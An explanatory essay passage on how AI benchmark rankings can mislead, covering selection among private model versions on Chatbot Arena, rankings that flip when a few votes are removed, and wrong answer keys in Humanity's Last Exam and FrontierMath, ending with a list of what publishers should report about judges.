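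The highest of many scores will usually be too high, even if the model versions are all equally good, because each score contains some random error. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but if the error has a standard deviation of ten points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation they found much bigger gains, but they report the size inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

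In its reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlapped, so the site had not really rated them differently. It also objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

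Arena seems right about the random error, since luck in early votes doesn't carry over to later ones. But some versions really are more popular than others, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a benefit if the more popular version is also better. But voters may prefer a version because it is right more often (a higher *p* in the formula at the start of this section) or because its mistakes are harder to spot (a higher *f*), and choosing the top-ranked version rewards both.

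Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about data. They estimate that Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all requests on Arena, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. Training a model on increasing amounts of Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a model as the judge, so the result can't show with certainty how people would vote. That is fair, but the small benefit on other tasks suggests that a model can get better at Arena's kind of request without getting much better in general.

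Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained that the site showed them too rarely, while Arena was defending its reputation. Singh and colleagues say access was unfair because only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

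Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but readers still don't learn how many versions the developer tried.

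### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would alter a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the leader.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
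| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| VisionArena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart. The second-placed version would have been first without two votes, in which it lost to far weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry method, such a loss is very unlikely, so it lowers a model's score more than a loss to a close rival does.

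This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so it made little sense to call either the best. The basketball ranking was nearly as fragile, so this fragility does not by itself show that the voters judged badly.

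Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were harder to change by removing votes because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compared only six models, which ranged widely in ability. Changing the order of models that are far apart requires removing more votes, whoever the judges are, so the result is weak evidence that expert judges make rankings more robust. Chatbot Arena and MT-bench both have verdicts from people and models, and neither kind of judge consistently produced more robust rankings.

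### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks with answer keys avoid most of these problems, but they depend on whoever writes the key. If a share *k* of the answers in it are wrong, even a perfect model can score only 1 − *k*. These errors cause a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time will be marked wrong on 62% of the questions, and errors in the key will cause only about one in 30 of those failures. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they will cause about half.

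*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The organisers told reviewers to expect to spend three to five minutes on each question, and didn't require them to check an answer that was outside their knowledge or would take more than five minutes to work out. The organisers also discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right.

That last rule, which removes questions that models answer correctly, makes the remaining questions harder but also raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models can solve 90% of the rest. The rule removes the questions they solve but keeps nearly every question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the remaining questions then have wrong reference answers.

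*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models tried it eight times, and an internal team made the final decision.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some of the revised questions had unclear wording or missing information rather than a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored seven to ten points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as part of their evidence. Human experts made the final decisions, but any mistake that several models shared may have influenced the new answer key.

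Even problems written by specialists can contain errors. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The group released a new version the following month, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of the group's posts, reports that scores rose but model rankings stayed much the same.

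If wrong answer keys lower every model's score equally, correcting them should leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes when some models' answers match the wrong keys, as in Jin and Zhu's audit of database questions, where the leader fell to seventh. Faulty unit tests can have the same effect on coding benchmarks.

Models now make these errors easier to find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models reason about statistics, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, then checked each against the original exam. This exposed two errors in the key to a high-school exam. But the method can't find a wrong answer in the key if most models give the same answer, so it tends to correct errors that lower scores and leave errors that raise them.

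Near the top of the scale, even a few corrections can change how a result looks. Suppose a model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, but three of those answers are marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. It will score 92%, and readers will think it made four mistakes instead of one.

### What to report about the judges

A score is much easier to interpret when its publisher describes the judges as well as the models. The most useful details are:

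- who the judges were, what they knew about the subject, and whether they had written the requests themselves
- what they could see and do, such as run the code or open the sources, and how long they took
- how often two judges agreed on the same output, with kappa and the share of passes
- how many right answers they rejected and how many wrong ones they accepted, separately for each model
- when they judged, and how their verdicts on unchanged reference outputs shifted over time
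- the exact version of each model, and how many other versions its developer tried
- the scores before and after any adjustment for style, with their margins of error
- who checked the answer key, and how they chose which answers to check

Few publishers provide all of this information. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) explains how the ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, which is more than many rankings do. By contrast, Surge AI doesn't say who the judges were in its audit of Arena votes.

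The separate error rates are probably the rarest item on the list, and they can change the result. Suppose accountants judge two models' sales reports and pass 76% of A's and 77% of B's. The publisher then checks some of the reports in a longer review and finds that the accountants had passed 90% of the correct reports from either model, but 22% of A's faulty reports and 31% of B's. The formula puts A's true accuracy at (0.76 − 0.22) / 0.68, or about 79%, and B's at (0.77 − 0.31) / 0.59, or about 78%. If the longer review covered only 50 faulty reports from each model, those error rates are uncertain by several points, and it is still unclear which model is better.
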